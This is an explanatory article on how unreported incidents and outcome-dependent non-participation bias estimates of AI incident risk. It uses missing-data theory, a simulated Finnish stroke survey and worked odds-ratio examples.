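# Missing reports and the estimated risk of AI incidents: simulating non-participation that depends on the outcome

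## Why it matters which AI incident reports are missing

AI incident databases collect reports of events in which an AI system contributed to harm or came close to causing it. Most reports are voluntary, as when a reader sends in a news story or a company decides to disclose an incident. Any such database therefore holds only a share of the incidents that happened, and usually nobody knows how large that share is. The same 100 reports for last year could mean that 200 incidents took place, if half were reported, or 20,000, if only one in 200 was.

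*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several purposes for incident reports, including preventing repeats of past harms, checking whether a safety measure works and estimating risks for insurance. The last two purposes require a rate, meaning the number of incidents per amount of AI use, which a list of incidents alone does not provide.

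The best-known public databases also differ in what they accept. The AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors review submissions from contributors, accepts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated service based on news reports, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to harm. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction between actual harms and potential dangers. A near miss can therefore be an incident in AIID and a hazard in AIM. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents,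 and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Unless the discussion concerns a particular database, an *AI incident* is any event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. A *recorded incident* is one that has been added to the database or official file being analyzed.

### Three factors behind one count

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, which an analyst may measure in uses, conversations or miles driven. *Risk* is the true number of incidents per unit of exposure. The *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident that happened becomes a recorded incident. Multiplying them gives the size of record to expect:

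**expected recorded incidents = exposure × risk × average reporting probability**

A chatbot with 10 million conversations a year and 20 incidents per million conversations has 200 incidents a year. A reporting probability of 50% yields 100 reports. At the same risk, a billion conversations would produce 20,000 incidents, but a reporting probability of 0.5% would again yield 100 reports.

The same arithmetic applies to a rising count. AIID's yearly total rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Wider use, more dangerous systems or a press more eager to report incidents could each account for the whole rise on its own. For example, if 2% of incidents reached the database in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, the total would have risen just as much with no change in the harm done.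 If use tripled while reporting held steady, the rise would mean that risk had fallen by nearly half. Writing in TIME, Booth (2026) cited rising AIID figures as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. He also mentioned the technology's widespread adoption over the year, but the count alone cannot separate the effect of wider use from that of greater risk.

Mengesha and colleagues studied one such case, conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations, the exposure, rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the risk, or harm per conversation, fell from 0.60 to 0.33. Over the same two years, the matching entries in AIID rose from two to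 twelve. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the harm rose by two thirds and the risk fell by almost half.

That fall deserves some caution. Both estimates start from the same user numbers, so the fall comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models' responses, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. In their uncertainty calculation, they assigned 59% to exposure growing while risk fell and 10% to both growing, and could not classify the remaining third or so.

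The "average" in the identity is taken over the incidents that happened, so it can change even when nobody's reporting habits do. If half of 100 severe incidents and one in twenty of 900 minor ones are reported, the file holds 50 severe and 45 minor incidents, and the average reporting probability is 9.5%. Severe incidents make up more than half of the file but only a tenth of all incidents. If the number of minor incidents doubles to 1,800 the next year, the file grows from 95 to 140, a rise of 47%, while the true number of incidents rises by 90%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on stable reporting biases to cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. They do cancel if the mix of incidents stays the same, but in this example the mix changed, so the file understated the increase even though reporting habits were stable.

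The identity also assumes that each entry represents one real incident, which is often not true in AIM. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their self-harm question. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained.

Could a clever analyst recover the three factors from the counts alone? Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out the standard statistical model, and it shows why not. Write $E$ for exposure, $r$ for risk and $p$ for the reporting probability. The true number of incidents $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean $Er$. Each incident then enters the record with probability $p$, which gives the recorded number $K$:

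$$N \sim \text{Poisson}(Er), \qquad K \mid N \sim \text{Binomial}(N, p), \qquad \text{hence} \quad K \sim \text{Poisson}(Erp).$$

The distribution of $K$ depends only on the product of the expected number of incidents and $p$. The record has mean 100 and a standard deviation of 10 whether there are 200 expected incidents and $p = 0.5$ or 20,000 and $p = 0.005$. Since the scatter from year to year is the same in both cases, further years of the same kind of data do not help to tell them apart. An analyst who treats the record as complete, with $p = 1$, will always find that the data fit.

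Estimating how many reports are missing requires information from outside the recorded counts. Tuberculosis notification is mandatory in Brazil, yet the country detected only 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to World Health Organization estimates cited in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018). Stoner and colleagues had no region with a complete count to learn from, so they had to give their model an explicit prior belief about the average reporting rate before it could estimate true cases from recorded ones.

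### Missing at random, and not

The size of the error that missing data cause depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians sort the reasons into three types, and one invented example can illustrate all three. A regulator asks 1,000 hospitals that use an AI triage tool to send in a form each year with their number of incidents. Six hundred of the hospitals are small and had one incident each. The other 400 are large; half of these had two incidents each and half had eight each. The true average is 2.6 incidents per hospital, but only 420 hospitals return the form.

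Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance of being missing doesn't depend on any of the data, seen or unseen. For example, a mailroom fire might destroy 580 forms regardless of who sent them. The surviving forms would average 2.6, apart from random variation.

Data are called *missing at random*, confusingly, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has observed. Suppose 30% of small hospitals and 60% of large ones return the form, because small hospitals have fewer staff to fill it in, and that among hospitals of the same size, the number of incidents doesn't affect whether they return it. The returned forms now average 3.3 incidents because large hospitals are over-represented. But the regulator knows every hospital's size, so it can weight the two groups back to their true shares, which gives an average of 2.6.

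Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values, even after accounting for the observed ones. Suppose the large hospitals with eight incidents fear lawsuits, and only 30% of them reply, compared with 90% of those with two. This is *outcome-dependent dropout*, in which the chance of not participating depends on whether, or how badly, the harm occurred. Large hospitals as a group still return 60% of their forms, so the reply rates by size are the same as before.

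| Type | Chance of being missing | Average on returned forms | After weighting by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | $P(M \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(M)$ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| At random | $P(M \mid Y_{obs}, Y_{mis}) = P(M \mid Y_{obs})$ | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Not at random | still depends on $Y_{mis}$ | 2.4 | 2.0 |

($M$ is the pattern of what is missing, $Y_{obs}$ the observed values and $Y_{mis}$ the missing ones. The true average is 2.6 throughout.)

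In the bottom row, weighting made the estimate worse because it removed the excess of large hospitals, which had been offsetting part of the effect of the missing reports. The regulator cannot detect the problem from the forms. It would receive the same forms from large hospitals, 180 reporting two incidents and 60 reporting eight, if replying were unrelated to incidents and most large hospitals really had two.

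Statisticians call missingness *ignorable* when modelling the data alone leads to the same conclusions as also modelling why some of the data are missing. According to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), missingness is usually ignorable when data are missing completely at random or at random, but not when they are missing not at random. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn that practitioners may take the term as broad permission to forget that anything is missing. When understaffed small hospitals fail to reply, for example, the regulator does not need to model their staffing but does need to weight the replies by hospital size.

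Seaman and colleagues also found that authors had used "missing at random" in two senses. Under the statistician Donald Rubin's original 1976 definition, the condition has to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A simulation repeats the data collection many times to measure how an estimate behaves across the repeats, so a rule for removing reports has to meet the stricter condition for its output to count as missing at random.

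Much of this theory concerns data sets with missing values, but an AI incident that nobody reported is missing from the data set entirely. If an AIID entry lacks the developer's name, its date and description may help an analyst guess the name. If no one sent in a report, there is no entry and no sign that one is missing. *Non-participation* is this second kind of gap, the absence of a whole person, organisation or report. The regulator could weight by hospital size only because it had a list of all 1,000 hospitals. An editor who collects news stories has no list of all AI systems in use, let alone of all the harm they did. English-language incidents may well be more likely to reach AIID, as Stanford HAI notes, but to correct for language an analyst would need to know how many incidents happened in each language, including unreported ones.

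### Events without non-events

An incident database contains only events, whereas a health survey includes people with and without the disease. Nobody files a report on a conversation that went well or a journey that ended without a crash, so data on non-events, and therefore on exposure, must come from another source. As a result, missing data affect a risk estimate differently than they would in a health survey.

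If a survey invites 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, and half stay away for reasons unrelated to health, it finds 50 ill among 500 participants. The estimate of 10% is correct because the people who stay away are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. An unreported AI incident is missing only from the numerator. If delivery robots make 1,000 trips with 100 incidents, and half of the incidents go unreported for reasons unrelated to their seriousness, the operator's log still shows 1,000 trips. The estimated risk is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is half the true rate. Random non-participation only reduces a survey's sample size, but even when incident reports are missing completely at random, the estimated risk falls in proportion to the share that is missing.

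The survey loses this protection when illness itself keeps people away. If half of the ill stay at home and all of the healthy come, 50 of the 950 participants are ill, or 5.3%, and the survey's estimate is nearly as wrong as the robot operator's.

Drug regulators have long worked with event-only data. The FDA, the US drug regulator, collects reports of suspected side effects in its Adverse Event Monitoring System and tells users that the reports cannot establish how often those effects occur. The system's dashboard also carries a disclaimer, described in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, that the data alone cannot show changes in event rates over time or support comparisons between products. Readers of AI incident counts like to use them for both purposes. Suppose chatbot A has 60 recorded incidents and chatbot B has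 30. If A has six times as many conversations, and incidents with either are equally likely to be recorded, A's risk per conversation is a third of B's. If A is also famous, so that its incidents are three times as likely to be recorded, its risk is a ninth of B's.

For many AI systems, outside figures for exposure are poor or missing. Mengesha and colleagues had ten documented cases through 2024 of wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors in the United States. They found a federal tally of about 60,000 searches by seven agencies, but no systematic count for state and local police, who run most of these searches. They instead used the share of jurisdictions that use the technology, which they extrapolated from 2020, and declined to classify the trend.

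### What a simulation adds

With real incident data, an analyst can compute an estimate but has no true figure to compare it with. In a simulation the true values are known, and Tikka, Hakanen and colleagues (2020) give this as a main reason for using simulated data to develop statistical methods. They built a simulated Finnish population to study stroke, described in *Simulation Framework for Realistic Large-scale Individual-level Data Generation*. Their software separates the events from the collection of data about them, and users can write a rule for any of the three types of missingness.

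Each run of the simulation starts with a chosen exposure and true risk, and draws incidents at random. It then removes people or reports by a stated rule, estimates the risk and the usual uncertainty interval as an analyst would from only the remaining data, and subtracts the true risk from the estimate. Over thousands of runs, the average difference is the bias, and the share of runs in which the interval contains the true risk is the *coverage*.

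Simulation can expose a failure that real data would hide. Brennan and colleagues generated sets of 50 counts in which one known variable drove the reporting probability, then tried to recover its effect with the standard model. However strong they made the true effect, the spread of estimates over 5,000 runs always included zero, so the model could not reliably establish even whether reporting rose or fell with the variable. An analyst with a single real data set of that kind would have had only one estimate and no way to see how unreliable it was.

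A simulation measures the error that results from the reporting rule its author wrote. It takes evidence from outside the simulation to establish which rule companies, users and journalists actually follow when they report an AI incident or keep quiet about it.

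## Simulating a population and who takes part: a Finnish stroke study

Tikka and colleagues used their simulated Finnish population to study non-participation, a problem in every health survey. Researchers invite people to an examination and follow them for ten years to see who has a stroke, but some of those invited never come. In the simulation, these absences lowered the estimated stroke rate by a quarter, while most of the estimated effects of risk factors changed little. The scripts for the software, Sima, are public, so readers can check the published description against the code and reuse the method.

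### Building the population

The simulation starts with 3.6 million people, about the number of Finns over 30 in 2017. Each has an age, a sex, a smoking status and health measurements, including blood pressure, cholesterol, waist size and body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). The simulated data also include whether each person has diabetes, has already had a stroke or has a parent who had one.

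The simulated ages follow official statistics, and the smoking rates come from a 2017 national health survey. Tikka and colleagues based the body measurements on Finnish data collected in 1992 for MONICA, a World Health Organization project on heart disease. They grouped the participants by age, sex and smoking, then drew the simulated values from a joint distribution fitted to each group, which preserves the links between measurements. Drawing each measurement separately would have given many simulated people implausible combinations, such as a BMI of 20 and a 120 cm waist.

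Other parts of the simulated population are more approximate. MONICA had no data on diabetes, so Tikka and colleagues assigned it using a published risk score, scaled so that 15% of men and 10% of women had the disease. For everyone aged 60 or over, including people in their nineties, the script draws blood pressure and waist size from MONICA participants in their sixties.

### Ten years, one day at a time

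On each simulated day, everyone alive grows a day older and may have a stroke, develop diabetes or die. The chance of a stroke comes from FINRISK, a Finnish score that turns a person's traits into a ten-year risk. To get a daily risk, Tikka and colleagues assumed that strokes arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$. If $p_{10}$ is the ten-year risk, then

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-p_{10})}{3650}, \qquad p_{\text{day}} = 1 - e^{-\lambda}.$$

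A ten-year risk of 10% becomes a daily risk of about 1 in 34,600. Dividing 10% by 3,650 days gives 1 in 36,500, which is slightly too low. At that daily risk, only 9.5% of people would have a stroke within ten years, because the risk applies each day only to those who haven't had one yet.

Anyone rebuilding the simulation should take this step from the code, because the preprint and the journal version, Tikka et al. (2021), both print the daily formula with a stray logit (the logarithm of the odds) on the left-hand side. With the formula as printed, about half the simulated population would have a stroke every day.

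The code also overstates stroke risk because it recalculates each person's daily risk from their current age, although a ten-year risk score already allows for ageing over the ten years. In effect, the simulation gives everyone the stroke risk of a person about five years older. By a rough calculation, the simulated ten-year risk for a low-risk man is nearly twice the FINRISK figure. This doesn't invalidate the test of non-participation, which compares estimates with the simulated population rather than with Finland, but it means the simulated stroke rate can't be used as Finland's.

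### Calibrating to official deaths

Some parameters had no direct source, so Tikka and colleagues set them by *calibration*, which means adjusting them until the output matches known figures. Two of the parameters govern deaths from other causes, and one governs deaths in the first 28 days after a stroke. An optimisation program runs the simulation for one year, compares the deaths with official statistics, changes the parameters and tries again. It uses the same random numbers each time, so a better fit reflects better parameters and not luck. The program minimises

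$$2000\left(\ln\frac{s}{S}\right)^2+\sum_{a=30}^{99} v_a\left(\ln\frac{d_a}{D_a}\right)^2,$$

in which $D_a$ is the official death rate at age $a$, $S$ is the official share of deaths due to stroke, and $d_a$ and $s$ are the matching simulated values. Because of the logarithms, a death rate that is 10% too high counts as much at 40 as at 60. The weights $v_a$ are 1 below age 80 and 100 from 80 onwards, and the weight on the stroke share is 2,000. Tikka and colleagues chose them by trial and error. After calibration, strokes caused 7.8% of simulated deaths, compared with 7.5% in the official statistics.

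That close match is weaker evidence than it looks because both targets concern deaths. A simulation that produced too many strokes could still match them if its death rate after each stroke was too low. A simulation of AI incidents calibrated only to recorded incidents would have the same weakness, since an analyst cannot separate risk from reporting using recorded counts alone.

### Who comes to the survey

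Sima simulates the population over ten years independently of the survey. The survey's sampling rule selects 10,000 people at random to be invited at the start of that period, excludes those who have already had a stroke, and determines by chance who does not take part.

The chance of staying away differs from person to person. Tikka and colleagues modelled it with a logistic regression, which works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Writing $M = 1$ for a person who stays away, the model is

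$$\ln\frac{P(M=1)}{P(M=0)} = -9.48 - 0.31\,(\text{woman}) + 0.11\,(\text{age}) - 0.09\,(\text{BMI}) + 0.69\,(\text{smoker}) + 0.04\,(\text{waist in cm}).$$

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an *odds ratio*, the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds ratio for smoking is 1.99, so a smoker's odds of not taking part are about twice those of a non-smoker who is otherwise the same. Each year of age multiplies the odds by 1.12, and ten years multiply them by about three. Women's odds are 0.73 times men's. The coefficients come from Finland's Health 2000 and Health 2011 surveys. *Systematic handling of missing data in complex study designs* (Härkänen, Karvanen and colleagues, 2016) describes how non-participation grew between the two surveys and became a major problem for the analysis.

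BMI and waist size have opposite effects on the odds of not taking part, with odds ratios of 0.91 per BMI point and 1.04 per centimetre of waist. Since BMI and waist size usually rise together, their effects largely cancel. A man with a BMI of 32 and a 108 cm waist has almost the same odds of not taking part as a man of the same age with a BMI of 23 and an 86 cm waist.

The scripts contain the coefficients for not taking part and for stroke, so both probabilities can be calculated for the same person. The table shows them for a man with a BMI of 27, a 97 cm waist, slightly raised blood pressure, ordinary cholesterol, no diabetes and no parent who had a stroke. The stroke figures are the FINRISK risks at his starting age.

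| Age | Stays away: non-smoker | Stays away: smoker | Stroke in ten years: non-smoker | Stroke in ten years: smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 70 | 39% | 56% | 10% | 16% |

The men most likely to have a stroke are also the least likely to take part, although the participation model does not include stroke.

### The rate fell and the ratios mostly held

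After ten simulated years, Tikka and colleagues compared three groups: the whole population, all the eligible people they had invited, and the people who took part. They calculated each group's stroke rate and fitted logistic regressions, separately for men and women, to estimate how much each risk factor multiplies the odds of a stroke when the other factors stay the same. The table shows the rate and some of the odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets.

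| | Whole population | Everyone invited | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes per 100,000 people a year | 723 | 728 | 543 |
| Smoking, men | 1.53 (1.50–1.55) | 1.67 (1.27–2.19) | 2.13 (1.52–2.96) |
| Diabetes, men | 2.31 (2.28–2.34) | 2.38 (1.87–3.02) | 2.30 (1.67–3.13) |
| Parent's stroke, men | 1.33 (1.31–1.35) | 1.41 (1.04–1.89) | 1.25 (0.83–1.84) |
| Smoking, women | 1.40 (1.37–1.44) | 1.62 (1.05–2.44) | 1.67 (1.01–2.66) |
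| Diabetes, women | 3.21 (3.16–3.27) | 3.37 (2.43–4.62) | 3.70 (2.54–5.34) |

The stroke rate in the sample of everyone invited was within 1% of the true rate, so random sampling caused little of the error. The rate among participants was 25% too low. The published rates imply that the roughly 17% of eligible people who did not take part had just under 40% of the strokes, and that their stroke rate was about three times that of participants.

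Tikka and colleagues invited 10,000 people, excluded 336 for an earlier stroke and lost 1,644 who declined. That should leave 8,020 participants, but they report 7,900. The journal version gives the same figures. Double counting cannot explain the gap, because subtracting anyone twice would make 8,020 too low, not too high. The gap of 120 people is too small to account for the fall in the stroke rate.

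A smaller example shows why non-participation affected the rate and the odds ratios so differently. Suppose a survey invites 10,000 non-smoking men aged 50 and 10,000 aged 70, with the chances of a stroke from the earlier table. Over ten years, 110 of the younger men and 1,000 of the older men have a stroke, a combined risk of 5.6%. If 6% of the younger men and 39% of the older men don't take part, the participants are 9,400 younger men, who have about 103 strokes, and 6,100 older men, who have 610. Their combined risk is only 4.6%, because a larger share of the older men is missing. But the risk among participants is still 1.1% at age 50 and 10% at age 70, so the odds of a stroke are still ten times as high at 70 as at 50.

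Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) give the general rule in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*. If the chance of being missing depends only on traits included in the regression, the regression's odds ratios are unbiased in large samples. This is because people with the same traits then have the same stroke risk whether or not they take part. The rule assumes that the regression has the right form. If smoking had a stronger effect in younger people, for instance, but the regression allowed only one effect for all ages, the estimate would be an average across ages and would change when older people stayed away.

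So an analyst could use this survey almost as it stands to find out whether smoking raises the risk of stroke, but not to find out how common stroke is. Most users of AI incident data want to know how often harm occurs, which is the second kind of question.

### One survey is not enough

Smoking in men is the main exception among the odds ratios. The estimate was 1.67 among everyone invited and 2.13 among the participants alone. The difference could be a real bias, but it could also be chance, because the participants' interval (1.52 to 2.96) just includes the population's 1.53. Tikka and colleagues drew only one survey, so their results cannot show which it is. Chance is unlikely to explain the simulation's 25% fall in the stroke rate, because the participants had about 430 strokes, and with that many, chance typically moves a rate by only about 5%.

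Repeating the survey would have been an easy remedy. A population of 3.6 million contains enough people for 360 separate surveys of 10,000, all from the same simulated ten years. The average of the 360 estimates would show whether non-participation pushes the smoking odds ratio upwards, and the 360 intervals would give the coverage. The scripts run each of the study's scenarios for reducing salt in the diet 100 times, but draw the survey only once.

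Non-participation also made the estimates less precise, in addition to any bias. Among all the men invited, the interval for a parent's stroke ran from 1.04 to 1.89, so an analyst would conclude that family history raises the risk. Among the participants it ran from 0.83 to 1.84, and the analyst would find no clear effect. Precision here depends heavily on the number of strokes, and the survey lost a much larger share of the strokes than of the people.

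The right benchmark for measuring the effect of non-participation is an odds ratio of 1.53 for smoking, because the same analysis gives that value when the whole population takes part. The rule that assigns strokes to simulated men uses a higher odds ratio, 1.65. Non-participation can't explain the difference, since nobody is missing from the regression that gives 1.53. Tikka and colleagues point to mismatches between their data sources, such as different definitions of a smoker, but these affect who smokes in the simulation, not how strongly smoking affects stroke. More likely causes are that the script recalculates risk daily and that it counts people who die of something else as never having had a stroke.

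Real surveys can lose many more people than this simulated one did. Härkänen, Jääskeläinen and colleagues report in *Randomized Comparison of Health Examination Nonparticipation and Questionnaire Nonresponse* that 67.6% of the people invited to a health examination in the recent Healthy Finland Survey attended it or filled in the questionnaire. The other 32.4% did neither, which is nearly twice the share missing from the simulation. If participation depended on age and smoking in the same way, the estimated stroke rate would probably fall further below the true rate.

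### How far the missing data are "ignorable"

Tikka and colleagues call the missingness ignorable because it does not depend on stroke itself. This is fair for the odds ratios, but it could mislead a reader who wants the stroke rate. The estimated rate is a quarter too low unless the analyst adjusts for the traits that led people not to take part.

In a real survey that adjustment would be incomplete. A population register could supply the age and sex of people who stayed away, but researchers would not know their waist size or whether they smoked. Staying away would then depend on unobserved values, so the data would be missing not at random by the usual definition. The odds ratios would still be valid, because Bartlett and colleagues' rule only requires the regression to include every trait that affects who is missing, even if those traits are unknown for the missing people.

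The Finnish study does not quite meet that requirement. BMI and waist size affect who takes part, but the stroke regression includes neither. It adjusts for blood pressure, cholesterol and whether people had diabetes at the start. In the code, BMI and waist size also affect who develops diabetes during the ten years, and diabetes raises the risk of stroke. Participation and stroke are therefore slightly related among people with the same recorded traits.

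This is an inference from the code. Tikka and colleagues did not measure the effect, but a rough calculation suggests that it is small. Take two men aged 60 with normal blood sugar, one slim and one with a BMI of 32 and a 108 cm waist. The slim man has about a 1% chance of developing diabetes within ten years, and the heavier man about 10%. Diabetes multiplies a man's odds of stroke by 2.4, but a new case is present for only about half of the ten years on average, so the added diabetes risk makes the heavier man's stroke risk about 1.06 times the slim man's. The two men are also almost equally likely to take part, because the effects of BMI and waist size on participation cancel. The gap in the regression is therefore unlikely to explain the jump in the smoking odds ratio from 1.67 to 2.13.

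With real data, an analyst has to look for signs of such a link because there is no simulation code that shows it. Bartlett and colleagues did this in a study of flying hours and later deaths among 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no BMI recorded. Crew members' age, sex, type of route and flying hours were related to whether their BMI was missing, but after adjusting for the other traits, the researchers found no evidence that missing BMI was related to death. They could check this because they had death records for crew members with no BMI. When a whole person is missing from the data, an analyst can do the same only with outside records, such as a register of deaths or hospital stays.

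In the Finnish simulation, the link between participation and stroke comes almost entirely from traits such as age and smoking. People decide whether to take part before the ten-year period begins, and the analysis excludes anyone who has already had a stroke, so no one stays away because of a stroke that the study later counts. The study therefore does not show the bias that arises when the outcome keeps people out of the data. With AI incidents, by contrast, a user or company usually decides whether to report after the harm has happened, knowing how bad it was.

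## What changes when dropout depends on the outcome

In the Finnish simulation, non-participation lowered the estimated stroke rate but barely changed most odds ratios. When participation depends on whether people fall ill, the odds ratios can also be biased. A survey with 80% participation can then show no link between smoking and stroke, even though smoking raises the odds of stroke by 65%.

### The estimated risk

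Let $r(y,x)$ be the chance that a person with outcome $y$ and risk factor $x$ takes part. The value of $y$ is 1 for a *case*, someone who has the outcome by the end of the study, and 0 for a non-case. The risk factor can be any yes-or-no trait, such as smoking or using one chatbot rather than another, and $x$ is 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who don't.

The simplest case is participation that depends on the outcome alone. Suppose 7% of people will have a stroke within ten years, roughly the figure in the Finnish simulation, and 50% of them take part, compared with 85% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people invited, 350 of the 700 future cases take part, and so do 7,905 of the 9,300 others. The estimated risk is then 350 out of 8,255, or 4.2%. The usual 95% interval runs from 3.8% to 4.7%, so over repeated surveys its coverage of the true 7% would be close to zero.

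Among participants, the odds of a stroke are 350 to 7,905, which equals the true odds of 700 to 9,300 multiplied by the ratio of participation rates, 0.50/0.85 = 0.59. The error depends only on this ratio. If just 5% of future cases and 8.5% of non-cases took part, the estimate would still be 4.2%, from a tenth as many people. A recruitment drive can make the estimate worse if it raises participation only among non-cases. Raising their rate from 85% to 95% would increase the overall response rate from 83% to 92% but lower the estimated risk from 4.2% to 3.8%.

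### The odds ratio

Now let participation depend on the risk factor too. Suppose researchers invite $N_x$ people with risk factor value $x$, whose true risk is $p_x$. On average, $N_x\,p_x\,r(1,x)$ cases and $N_x(1-p_x)\,r(0,x)$ non-cases take part. Dividing one by the other gives the odds among participants:

$$\frac{p_x}{1-p_x}\times\frac{r(1,x)}{r(0,x)}.$$

The observed odds ratio is this quantity at $x=1$ divided by the same quantity at $x=0$. The true odds combine into the true odds ratio, and the participation rates combine into a single factor:

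$$\text{OR}_{\text{observed}}=\text{OR}_{\text{true}}\times\frac{r(1,1)\,r(0,0)}{r(1,0)\,r(0,1)}.$$

The factor is 1 whenever participation is the product of an outcome part and a risk-factor part, $r(y,x)=t(y)\,s(x)$, because $t(1)$, $t(0)$, $s(1)$ and $s(0)$ then each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancel. This means that becoming a case has to lower participation by the same proportion in people with and without the risk factor. Bartlett and colleagues give the condition for regressions that include other traits, where participation only has to factor this way among people who share those traits. The odds ratio is then correct in large samples, but the regression's intercept, which sets the absolute risk, is still wrong if participation depends on the outcome.

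If instead 30% of smokers who become cases take part, along with 50% of other cases and 85% of all non-cases, the factor is (0.30 × 0.85)/(0.50 × 0.85), or 0.6. A true odds ratio of 1.65, the value used to simulate strokes in Finnish men, is then estimated as 0.99. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 non-smokers and 10,000 smokers, assuming a true risk of 6% in non-smokers.

| Who takes part | Overall participation | Risk, non-smokers | Risk, smokers | Odds ratio |
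|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 1.65 |
| Smokers who become cases are especially likely to stay away | 81% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.99 |
| All smokers are more likely to stay away, by the same proportion | 66% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 1.65 |

In the bottom row, smokers who stay healthy take part at 51% instead of 85%. The survey loses another 3,000 people, and the odds ratio returns to its true value. But the risks are still too low, and so is the difference between them. Smoking adds 3.5 strokes per 100 people in the full population but 2.2 per 100 among these participants.

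A simulation by Bartlett and colleagues gives a good check on the formula. They took 15,683 complete records from their study of British flight crew and deleted some of them under each of eight rules, repeating this 10,000 times per rule. In the full data, crew with at least 5,500 flying hours had about twice the odds of dying as crew with fewer than 400. Under one rule, long flying hours made a record more likely to be kept if the person had died and less likely if not. The average odds ratio rose to about 16, close to the 15 that the formula gives. Another rule also depended on both death and flying hours, but through a separate factor for each. It deleted three quarters of the records, and the average odds ratio was 2.1.

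An ordinary logistic participation rule in a simulation doesn't split in this way. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, show that the odds ratio is biased even when the outcome and the risk factor enter such a rule without an interaction. This is because a logistic rule multiplies the odds of taking part, but the condition applies to the probabilities. Suppose that healthy non-smokers take part at 85%, that becoming a case lowers this to 50%, and that smoking halves anyone's odds of taking part. Participation is then 74% for healthy smokers and 33% for smokers who become cases. This multiplies the odds ratio by 0.77, so 1.65 becomes 1.27.

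The same logistic rule causes much less bias when few people take part, because small odds and small probabilities are nearly equal. If healthy non-smokers take part at 5% and the other effects on the odds stay the same, 1.65 becomes 1.62. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* analyzes this kind of bias using the logarithm of the probability, which turns a product of two parts into a sum.

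### How participation can depend on something that has not happened yet

Participation in a health survey can be related to a later stroke even though the stroke can't affect the decision to take part. Poor health can keep a person from taking part today and also cause a stroke eight years later. If the researchers haven't measured health, participation will be related to the later stroke even among people with the same recorded traits.

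Moser, Bopp and Zwahlen (2018), in *Calibration adjustments to address bias in mortality analyses due to informative sampling*, studied this problem in Switzerland, which in 2010 replaced its ten-yearly census with population registers and a yearly survey of a sample of residents. The registers cover everyone, so they could compare deaths in the sample with deaths in the whole population aged 15 and over. People who died in 2011 had 0.67 times the odds of being in the 2010 sample as people who survived the year. From the published counts, 62 in every 10,000 people in the sample died that year, compared with 91 in every 10,000 in the population. The statistical office's survey weights correct for traits such as age, sex and region but did not remove the error. With those weights, the estimated remaining life expectancy of a man aged 30 was 53.4 years, compared with 50.9 years in the population.

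To test the explanation, Moser and colleagues simulated a million people with an unmeasured health status. Older men were more likely to be in poor health. Poor health multiplied both the odds of not responding and the death rate by four. They varied the share of people who died (10% or 25%), the sample size (1% or 10% of the population) and the share who didn't respond (10% or 25%), with 1,000 runs. Without weights, the estimated death rates were biased in every scenario. Moser and colleagues suggest that relative measures such as odds ratios may be less biased, although they measured only death rates in the simulation.

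To see how large an error effects of that size could cause, suppose a fifth of the people invited are in poor health. Among healthy people, 10% don't respond and 5% die during the study. People in poor health have four times the odds of not responding, so 31% don't respond, and four times the risk of dying, so 20% die. Then 80% of those who will die take part, compared with 86% of the rest, and the estimated risk of death is 7.4% when the true risk is 8%. This error is much smaller than in the example with participation rates of 50% and 85%.

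Data from Finland's Health 2000 survey show almost the same result. In *Adjustment for survey non-participation using record linkage and multiple imputation*, McMinn, Martikainen and colleagues (2021) linked hospital and death records up to 2012 to everyone invited to take part. Of the people who didn't return the questionnaire, 18.8% later died and 6.2% had an alcohol-related hospital stay or death, compared with 13.1% and 3.4% of participants. This implies that about 80% of the people who later died had taken part, compared with 86% of the others. Using participants alone would have understated deaths slightly, at 13.1% instead of 13.6%, and alcohol-related harm proportionally more, at 3.4% instead of 3.8%.

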